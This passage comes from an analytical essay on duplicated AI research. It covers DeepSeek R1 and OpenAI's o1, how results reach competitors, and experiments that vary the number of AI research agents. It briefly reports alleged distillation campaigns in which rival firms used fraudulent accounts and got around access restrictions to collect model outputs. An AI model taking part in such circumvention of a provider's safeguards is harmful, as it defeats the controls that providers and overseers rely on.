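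DeepSeek also tried two more complicated methods early in the project: a process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, and tree search, which explores many possible continuations, as chess programs do. Neither worked well enough to justify the resources it needed in large-scale training. Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports results on par with o1's from a similar recipe that uses neither method. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* observed that other teams trying to reproduce o1 were also moving away from explicit search. Several companies therefore probably ran similar failed experiments. If o1 used neither method, OpenAI could have spared them much of this work by saying so.

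Whether DeepSeek also copied from OpenAI is disputed. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers from those models.

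To test whether its method needed examples from o1, DeepSeek applied it to a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard instruction-trained version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce large gains without examples from o1. But R1 scored 80% on the 2024 exam, so the test cannot show that R1 did not benefit from OpenAI's outputs. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, gives a better reason to believe DeepSeek. He notes that other laboratories have since had good results with its method.

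The later teams got different parts of their work from different places:

| Part of the work | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Knowing that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought works | OpenAI's announcement, which Moonshot cites |
| DeepSeek's formula for rewarding answers | DeepSeek's own research, published in 2024 |
| Doing without tree search and process reward models | DeepSeek's own failed experiments; Moonshot also did without them |
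| Some general knowledge in R1's base model | OpenAI models' answers on public web pages |
| Examples of o1's reasoning | Disputed; DeepSeek denies using any |

Repeating the final training was cheap. DeepSeek's R1 cost about $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for its base model. These figures greatly understate the cost of the repeated research because they leave out work such as failed experiments. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cites an analysis that put the full cost of the base model much higher.

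Once DeepSeek published the method and weights for its R1 model, other teams no longer had to work out a method themselves. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in a *Nature* news article that Scientific American reprinted in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

### How results reach competitors

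People carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on Gemini, moved to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic.

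Even if people who leave a company take no documents, they remember which experiments failed, and papers often leave that out. Secrecy may also encourage people to leave. The company that collected the data thinks DeepMind's publication rules made DeepMind less attractive to researchers, so the rules may have helped spread some of the results they were meant to keep inside the company.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, let other companies use a result without repeating the work behind it. R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that companies that mainly sell closed models also release some open ones, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. But the weights do not include the training data or a record of failed experiments, so a company that wants to train a better model from scratch may still have to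 repeat much of the research.

A company can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek compared distillation with repeating the research, starting both from the same 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought the model's AIME score to 47.0%. Training it on 800,000 examples written by R1, without reinforcement learning, brought the score to 72.6%. For a company with a small model, distillation was cheaper and more effective than repeating the research. DeepSeek cautions that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

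In 2026, American companies accused Chinese competitors of large-scale distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. These accusations come from competitors, but Reuters also found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

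Distillation spreads a model's abilities but not the method that produced them. It can reduce repeated work among companies trying to catch up, but leading companies still have to discover each new method for themselves.

### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI usually last months. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones (Fortune, 2026). In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

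These estimates compare released models, so they may miss part of a company's lead. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and other work before releasing GPT-4. If a leader holds a finished model for six months, and a rival finishes and immediately releases an equally good one three months after the leader's release, the real gap is nine months.

A short lag does not show whether rivals copied a result or rediscovered it. Suppose a method takes a year to develop from scratch:

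| | Rival works independently | Rival learns from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| When the rival starts | Four months after the leader starts | When the leader announces its result |
| Time the rival needs | 12 months | 4 months, because it has good clues |
| Lag behind the leader | 4 months | 4 months |
| Work the rival repeats | 12 months | At most 4 months |

The lag is the same in both cases, but the independent rival repeats at least three times as much work. Lags can also be short because companies read the same public papers and buy similar chips. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) found that several Chinese models released within weeks of each other used similar techniques.

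Records of when each team started and which experiments failed would help to distinguish independent work from work that followed another company's lead. DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest that it was not simply following OpenAI's method, while Moonshot's citation of o1 suggests that it learned from OpenAI which direction to take.

### Five laboratories or one

A simplified example compares five equal laboratories that share nothing with one laboratory that has all their researchers and computing power. It assumes that everyone starts with the same knowledge, that λ is 0.5 for a laboratory's combined resources, and that progress means improvement in the best model anyone has.

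Each small laboratory advances at a pace of 1. Because none can use the others' results, the best model also advances at a pace of 1, even if all five make different discoveries. The large laboratory advances at 5^0.5, or 2.24, so it would achieve in 5.4 months what the separate laboratories achieve in a year. If all five were doing identical work, four-fifths of their research would be repetition, but eliminating it would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.24, because a laboratory's pace grows more slowly than its number of researchers.

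The advantage of merging depends heavily on λ. The large laboratory would be 3.3 times as fast as a typical separate one at λ = 0.75, but only 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.2. Random variation in pace also slightly favours separate laboratories, because only the fastest one counts. If their pace varied with a standard deviation of 30%, the fastest of the five would on average advance at about 1.35 times the typical pace, almost as fast as the large laboratory at λ = 0.2.

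The assumption that laboratories share nothing is unrealistic. If they instead shared every result at once, the benefit of merging would depend on why λ is low:

| Arrangement, at λ = 0.5 | Pace of the best model |
|---|---|
| Five laboratories that share nothing | 1 |
| One laboratory five times as large | 2.24 |
| Five that share everything, if the losses come from a shortage of good projects | 2.24 |
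| Five that share everything and divide up the projects, if the losses come from coordination inside each laboratory | 5 |

In the third row, every new researcher makes good projects scarcer, so which company employs the researcher makes no difference. In the last row, small laboratories avoid the coordination problems of a large one, and merging them would cut progress by more than half. Real AI companies share some results after a delay, so they fall between the first row and the last two.

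### Whether to merge, share or compete

A merged laboratory would make each mistake only once. It could also pool the companies' chips for larger experiments, which matters if some methods work only at a scale that no single company can afford. Sharing results offers some of these benefits without a merger, particularly if companies also report failures, as DeepSeek did. But a company that publishes an expensive result gives up part of its lead, and it might do less research if it had to publish everything immediately.

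Separate companies are more likely than one large laboratory to try different approaches, which raises the chance that at least one works. A large laboratory could also fund several methods, but its managers might put everyone on the one they like best. Trammell makes a similar point about researchers who think alike, arguing that "a hundred Einsteins" might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The advantage of having separate companies is smaller if they hire each other's staff and chase the same benchmarks, because they are then more likely to try the same things.

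Competition also pushes companies to work faster. OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in late 2025 when Gemini 3 threatened ChatGPT's lead. A merged laboratory would have no such rival. But competition can also draw companies towards quick, less valuable projects, as it does in the patent-race models.

Separate teams can also catch each other's errors. DeepSeek warned that its failures with tree search and process reward models did not prove that those methods could never work. If the only laboratory working on them had given up, nobody else could discover if that was a mistake. Repeating a failed experiment is most useful when the second team knows how the first one failed and can change something, which requires companies to publish their failures.

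## Experiments that vary the number of AI research agents

An experimenter can give the same problem to one copy of an AI model and then to a hundred, all with the same abilities, tools and starting knowledge. This comes close to the sudden increase in the number of researchers that economists would need to measure λ. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. Extra agents usually helped, but the estimated benefit depends so much on how progress is measured that the same results can imply a λ of 0.1 or of 1.

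### From one agent to 1,024

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of team sizes. The agents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and had six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch. They could run the original but not read its code or use the internet. Hidden tests then measured how often the copy behaved like the original.

The agents had no manager. Each one claimed part of the work on a shared board, wrote the code, compared its behaviour with the original's and merged it into the team's common version. The board also listed facts that agents had confirmed and approaches that had failed.

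Zhan and colleagues chose the five hardest programs from a set of 200. They tried the largest team only on pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

| Agents | Tests passed, pandoc | Tests passed, average of five programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 19.3% |
| 8 | – | 20.7% |
| 32 | – | 26.5% |
| 128 | 50.9% | 28.8% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | – |

If we treat the pass rate on pandoc as output, the implied exponent on the number of agents is 0.08 from one agent to 128 and 0.04 from 128 to 1,024. Over the whole range it is 0.07, so doubling the number of agents would raise the pass rate by about 5%. The average pass rate for the five programs rose unevenly, by 1.4 percentage points from one agent to eight and by 5.8 from eight to 32.

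### Why this exponent is not λ

Agents probably pass the easy tests first, so each additional percentage point takes more work and the pass rate understates the gain from adding agents. If the total work needed doubles with every ten points, the 1,024 agents did 4.3 times as much useful work as the single agent, although their pass rate was only 1.6 times as high. The exponent is then 0.21 instead of 0.07. The pass rate also cannot exceed 100%, so when a team is already near that limit, adding agents can raise it only slightly, even if they do much more useful work.

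Comparing how long teams take to reach the same score avoids this problem. On pandoc, 128 agents were passing more than 30% of the tests at the 30-minute checkpoint. A team of 32 first did so at the 60-minute checkpoint, and a team of eight at the 90-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents therefore needed about a third of the time, which implies a λ of about 0.4. This figure is rough, partly because the checkpoints were far apart. Zhan and colleagues also started only one agent every 30 seconds, so about 60 of the 128 were working after half an hour.

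The larger teams also used far more computing power. The 1,024 agents worked about 4,800 agent-hours, compared with six for the single agent. This comparison is right for a company that buys more chips to run more agents. A company with a fixed number of chips would gain less, because each new agent would leave less computing power for the others.

Rebuilding pandoc is also more engineering than research. The agents knew the goal was achievable, could check each piece against the original, and could work on different features separately. Researchers often don't know whether an approach will work, and may need the result of one experiment to choose the next.

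### Eight agents in machine-learning competitions

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to AI research. These were 30 past Kaggle competitions in which people had tried to build the most accurate predictive model. Each agent used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and had its own graphics chip. Whenever an agent finished a solution, the system added it to a common pool and gave the agent one or two earlier solutions to improve or combine. The score is the average percentage of human competitors that the agents' final solution would have beaten.

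| | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents that share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

After 24 hours, eight agents scored 26% more than one agent, which implies an exponent of 0.11. But eight agents scored slightly more after three hours than one agent did after 24, so they reached the same level at least eight times as fast. By this measure, λ is about 1. The scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the second estimate is imprecise, but the two estimates are much too far apart for noise to explain the difference.

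Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight agents. With N agents working for t hours,

score = 100 · g / (1 + g)

g = 0.973 · log₁₀(1 + 2.631t) · log₁₀(1 + 4.854N)

The formula fits the average scores closely (R² = 0.98). It implies that eight agents need about 4.3 hours to match what one agent achieves in 72. That is 17 times as fast, which would mean a λ of about 1.35.

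A λ above 1 is plausible here because a lone agent can spend days refining a mediocre approach, while a group with a common pool can switch to a better approach. The last row of the table supports this. Eight agents that shared nothing improved quickly at first, but after 72 hours they were only 1.7 points ahead of the single agent.

The formula is much less reliable for larger teams. It is built so that every extra agent raises the score, which approaches 100 as the team grows. It predicts that going from four agents to eight adds about four points at both 24 and 72 hours, but the score rose by only 0.6 points at 24 hours and fell by 0.5 at 72 hours.

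### One large team or ten small ones

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 100 agents working separately, in ten teams of ten, and in one team of 100. Only the best result counted. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and worked on most tasks for 12 hours. Team members had no manager but could post and read notes on a forum.

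The table shows five of the 12 tasks. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Writing formal mathematical proofs | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Finding a source of water pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
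| Speeding up part of a language model | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Speeding up a model's text generation | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

On the first task, the separate agents scored almost exactly what the best-of-N model predicts. One agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten should average 70.3 and the best of 100 should average 81.7. The actual figures were 69.1 and 81.5. If output is measured as the gain over a single agent's average score, the increase from ten agents to 100 implies a λ of 0.24.

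Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. Team members built on each other's successes, which raised the typical result, and the ten teams still provided ten attempts to choose from. In the last task in the table, nearly every attempt scored zero, so team members had little to share.

Wang and colleagues compared ways of organizing 100 agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten outscored a single team of 100 on every task, by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the single team also scored below the best of 100 separate agents. Increasing the single team from 64 members to 100 lowered its score on all four tasks, which corresponds to a negative λ.

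Copying is one likely reason, because it narrows the search, as it did in the human experiments on constant sharing. In a team of nine working on the pollution problem, one agent found a new best solution and six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes. Eight of the nine agents ended with the same score.

The forum may also have been a poor fit for large teams. In teams of 64 or 100, its index listed only the newest 100 posts and those an agent had not read, so an agent could easily lose track of older findings. Wang and colleagues ran at most two teams of 100 per task, too few to give precise estimates. The best team size also varied by task. Ten teams of ten did best on three of the four tasks, but on the network task two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100.

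A stronger model may gain less from teamwork when the tasks are easy for it. Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and teams of ten beat separate agents throughout on only three. All these comparisons depend on a program that can pick out the best result, whereas a laboratory with ten competing theories might need months of work to find out which is right.

### When a single agent runs out of ideas

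Part of the benefit of having several agents comes from their fresh starts. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four separate agents and a team of four, giving each setup the same total budget of $20 or $40 per task. The team members could see each other's solutions, and three times during the run they discarded their notes, conversations and earlier attempts and restarted from the best solution so far. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the figures are averages of three runs.

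| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team of four with fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, score in thousands | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Code for a simulated chip, cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle, score | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Nanochat, prediction error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents beat one agent on three tasks but did no better on nanochat, where agents try to improve a five-minute training run for a small language model. These results show that several short searches can be better than one long search, but they do not measure λ, because each of the four agents had only a quarter of the single agent's budget.

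Agents made smaller and smaller changes as their sessions went on. In the programming contest, they first edited about 100 lines at a time, but by the fourth dollar of spending the single agent was changing only a few. On the chip task, single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without producing a new version of the code, and these turns used two-thirds of the money. One agent wrote that 1,710 cycles was the machine's practical limit, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team reached 1,077.

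To separate the effect of fresh starts from that of teamwork, Tan and colleagues took agents that had stalled on the programming contest and let each make 30 more proposals. A single agent improved its score by 1.6% if it continued its old session and by 4.5% if it started again from its best solution. For a team of four, the gains were 1.4% and 9.2%. The team's fresh start cost more than four times as much as the single agent's, and its gains varied widely between runs, so fresh starts may not be better value for a team than for a single agent.

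Wang and colleagues saw progress stall in the same way on their network task. The average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after 12. When two agents worked separately for six hours each, also a total of 12 agent-hours, the better one scored 57.6. A team of two did about as well, at 57.4.

Doubling one agent's speed usually helps more than adding a second agent, but on these figures the reverse is true. An agent that worked twice as fast would do 12 hours of work in six, but it would gain less than a second agent would add. The cause seems to be how agents behave in long sessions rather than the nature of the problem, so better memory or regular fresh starts could restore the advantage of speed. Until then, comparisons between many agents and one long-running agent will tend to overstate λ. This applies to the value of 1 or more from the Kaggle competitions.

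### More agents with the same number of experiments

In the experiments above, larger teams could also try more solutions. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) instead varied team size while keeping the total number of experiments roughly the same. Some agents analysed results and proposed experiments, while others ran them. The agents discussed proposals on a forum, kept a list of dead ends and regrouped when progress stopped. All used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

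| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug side effect (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a virus protein (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Nanochat (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

Adding agents did not steadily improve results, and the team of 14 was never the best. Most figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. On the side-effect task, for example, three runs with nine agents averaged 0.853, barely above the single result for 14. The decline on the protein task is probably real, because three runs with nine agents gave similar results, averaging 0.663, far below the 0.874 that two agents achieved.

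The nanochat runs suggest one reason the largest team did worse. Gao and colleagues define a round as each agent acting once. Two agents took about 26 rounds to complete 51 experiments, while 14 agents completed 50 in about four. The larger team therefore had far fewer chances to learn from one set of results before choosing the next experiments, as in the search models where people run all their tests at once.

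Larger teams could still be faster. Nine agents took about eight rounds to reach the nanochat score that two agents reached in 26. If every round took the same time, 4.5 times as many agents would be 3.25 times as fast, giving a λ of 0.78. This speedup is a projection, because Gao and colleagues ran the agents one after another.

Gao and colleagues also measured how quickly the same team of agents worked with more graphics chips. The time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one chip to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four. These figures fit Amdahl's law if about 70% of the time can be divided among chips, which would limit the speedup to about 3.3 times, however many chips were added. The rest of the time goes mainly on the agents' own reasoning and on reading and writing data. The researchers think they could reduce this delay by letting each chip start the next experiment as soon as it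 is free.

### Repeated work despite shared notes

Agents can repeat each other's work even when they could easily avoid it. CORAL is a system in which several long-running agents choose their own experiments and record their discoveries in a shared memory. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) used it in *Stateless Language Agents* to rewrite libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language. Two of the agents started from the same version of the program, added the same feature and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

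The first overlap is easy to understand because two copies of a model looking at the same program may well choose the same next step. The second is more worrying because the information needed to prevent it was available. A note prevents duplication only if other agents read it before they start and then choose something else. In these two steps, the second agent added almost nothing except a check on the first. Zhang and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a problem, so it does not show how often agents overlap like this.

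Wang and colleagues found that 86% of teams working on the pollution problem began announcing experiments before running them, although nobody had told them to. In two runs, Wang and colleagues could match each announcement with what the agents later submitted. In 43% of these cases, the agent announced a combination of settings that nobody had tried and then tested it within two minutes. In another third, a teammate had already tried the announced combination a few minutes earlier.

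A repetition rate of a third is far higher than the 2.5% of protein projects that finish second or later, but the two rates are hard to compare because agents could submit a new combination every two minutes, so repeating one took little time, while a protein structure can take years. Two runs are also not enough to show whether the rate rises with team size, which it must do for duplication to lower λ.

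Agents may also stop doing useful work without repeating anything. In another CORAL run, on a program for graphics chips, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The agents used another 769 million without improving on it. They used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions and repeatedly declared their solutions optimal. Counting the agents in such a run would greatly overstate how much research they did.

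### Roles and managers

A team can reduce overlap by giving its members different roles. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song et al., 2026) compared three ways of organising four agents that were trying to make programs for graphics chips run faster. The agents worked separately in the first version, shared their findings in the second, and shared their findings and had different roles in the third. Each role came with its own background knowledge, procedures and advice on which ideas to pursue, but every agent still worked on the whole problem.

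Sharing without roles had mixed results. With OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, it produced faster programs on all four tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it helped on one task but made the final program 31% slower on another and 13% slower on a third. No version produced a working program for Luna's fourth task. Sharing with roles gave the fastest program in all seven remaining cases, and these programs took 2% to 28% less time to run than those from separate agents.

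If the three versions were equally good, one chosen in advance would win all seven cases by chance about once in 2,187 times. A few of the differences are tiny, though, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs. They suggest that sharing works better when agents have different approaches to share. In their system, the lead agent could pass an unsolved problem to only one other agent, so that the whole team would not pursue the same uncertain explanation.

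Evidence on whether managers help is contradictory. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all work and received all reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both ordinary teams and separate agents at every budget. On the pollution problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could not learn directly from each other.

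Zhang and colleagues tested an "Advisor" agent that reads a summary of what every worker has tried and assigns each one a specific experiment. Without these assignments, average progress was lower in every comparison and workers repeatedly built the same feature. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. The Advisor used stronger models (GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8), software prepared its summaries, and workers made several attempts at each assignment before the Advisor intervened again. With 15 workers instead of one, the system used the same number of tokens 6.6 to 7.3 times as fast. In one comparison, larger groups fell behind early but ended almost level with the smallest group. Where the final results are equally good, the faster token use implies a λ of about 0.7.

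Agents can also learn to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a small company, with a lead agent that can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents received the same reward for the company's result. The company scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. When two other models without this training used the same arrangement, each did worse than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

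Much of the company's advantage came from using more computing power. A single agent that could write as many tokens as the company recovered about four-fifths of the average gain. The main benefit of working in parallel was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculate that companies reached similar scores in about a third of the time. For nine agents, that speedup would correspond to a λ of 0.5. Because training made such a difference, experiments with agents that were never trained to cooperate may underestimate λ for future models.

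### Larger projects without a comparison

Some of the most impressive results from parallel agents provide little evidence about λ because nobody repeated the projects with a different number of agents. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 Claude agents built a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. According to Zhan and colleagues, the agents chose their own tasks, coordinated through lock files and merged their changes without a manager. Locks can prevent more duplication than notes if agents must check for them before starting a task.

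OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. According to Zarov and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced the final proof. This shows that a very large group can solve a hard research problem, but not how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

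## How shared weights and shared knowledge affect duplication

Copies of one AI model can avoid several of the losses that human researchers cause each other, because a company can brief them all at once and tell each one what to work on. But copies also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Whether λ is higher for copies than for people depends on which effect is stronger and on how much companies can make the copies differ.

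### Why copies may waste less effort than people

A new copy of an AI researcher needs no training period, unlike the recruits added to the late software project Brooks describes. Trammell adds that copies can start with the same context (the same instructions, notes and code) and share their experiment logs. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can usefully work in parallel.

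One limit is how much each copy can read. If every copy in a team of 10,000 wrote a 500-word note each hour, each would have to read about five million words an hour to keep up with the others, so very large teams will need summaries or managers, as large human teams do.

Copies also have no careers to protect. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, argue that scientists withhold results because the system rewards whoever is first, so several groups test the same hypothesis. Scientists also seldom publish failures, whereas agents log every dead end by default, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A copy loses nothing by accepting an unfashionable project that an ambitious scientist might refuse.

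Copies of a model may not share their results even when they have no reason to hide them. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 spend 104 hours training a small language model. For almost 16 hours, the copies looked at each other's files but left each other no notes and used none of the models the others had trained. Then the operator told them the final result would be the team's joint submission. Less than a minute later, one copy fetched a model that another had trained. When one of them found a better training method, all four were using it within six hours.

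This cooperation may not extend beyond one company. Oyama and colleagues note that most studies of AI research teams assume a single organisation controls all the agents. Copies working for rival companies would presumably keep secrets from each other if their owners wanted them to.

### Why copies may repeat each other more

Two copies of a language model with the same weights and context assign the same probabilities to what to try next. Random sampling means the copies do not behave identically, but the same few options remain the most likely for both. The shared context that saves training time therefore also makes duplication more likely.

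In the Athanor experiment, all four copies chose the same public dataset within the first hour, and it supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in each copy's first training mixture. They looked at only 43 of the 447 available datasets and never ran a controlled comparison between their chosen dataset and another. After 36 hours, one copy noticed that the whole team depended on one dataset and trained a new model on other data. The copy abandoned the new model because it scored about 55, while the team's best model at the time scored about 62.

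The first choice of dataset may have been right. The team's final model scored 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version released by the base model's developer. But the team had spent a day and a half improving models built on the original dataset before anyone tried an alternative, so the test was hardly fair to the new one.

Copies may also share gaps in what they know. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the example of battery materials that several laboratories tested and abandoned without publishing the failures. A model trained on the scientific literature cannot learn about these failures, so every copy may recommend the same material. Bisht and colleagues also blame the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, because people tend to prefer familiar ones.

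Identical copies of a model sometimes go in different directions. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight runs of the same model on one research task, all from the same starting point. They got stuck at different levels, with final scores from 68.3 to 100. A company that keeps the best of several runs can benefit from this variation without doing anything to create it.

Trammell accepts that today's copies are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. But artificial neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, and Trammell expects that further training, and letting copies learn from different experiences, will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. These copies would no longer have identical weights, so they might lose some of the advantages of shared knowledge. Most experiments so far have tried simpler changes,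 such as giving each copy different instructions.

### Counting different ideas

An early measurement suggested that AI-generated research ideas have very little variety. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) used AI to generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics. Software scored how similar the ideas were in meaning, and an idea counted as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and by the end almost every new idea was a repeat. Reviewers still rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, by 5.6 points to 4.8 on average, so a model can produce good ideas but quickly run out of new ones.

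λ would be lower if there were fewer ideas to find. Under the formula Kornish and Ulrich used for students' ideas, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 gives a λ of 0.40 if there are 200 ideas to find, and 0.84 if there are 1,100, about as many as they estimated for classroom technology.

The figure of 200 is probably too low, though, because each idea could match any of up to thousands of earlier ones by chance. Suppose all 4,000 ideas were different, but any two had an independent 0.5% chance of scoring above 0.8. Si and colleagues' method would still have found only about 200 distinct ideas.

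In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used similar scores to compare more than 70 language models. They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per prompt. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

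But answers to the same question share a subject and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is repetition, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

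Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so this may reflect human habits as much as a fault in the models. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compares models with people directly. The metaphors that models wrote while imitating different people were less varied than those of every human group. Making the models' word choices more random increased the variety but made the writing less fluent.

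### Mistakes that different models share

A laboratory that uses models from several companies may gain only a little variety. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses to extend each paper. Ten hypotheses from a single model were equivalent to 2.9 completely different ones in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised these figures to only 3.6 and 3.1.

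These counts also depend on similarity scores, so they probably understate the number of distinct hypotheses. That matters less when comparing one model with ten, because the same measure is used for both. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar pattern in product ideas. Better prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but every model still favoured digital technology.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors three models made when forecasting the answers to 568 questions.

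| Test | Models | Agreement in errors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, first set | 349 | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% by chance |
| Multiple-choice questions, second set | 71 | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% by chance |
| Forecasts | 3 | Average correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models could become more alike as they improve. But a shared error doesn't always mean that two models are alike, because some wrong answers would mislead anyone. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and appear to share an error.

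The three forecasting models make such similar errors that adding more forecasts from models like them would improve the average little. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging any number of forecasts is at best as good as averaging 1.3 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five. However, the human range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the true difference between models and people may be smaller.

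### Giving each copy a different direction

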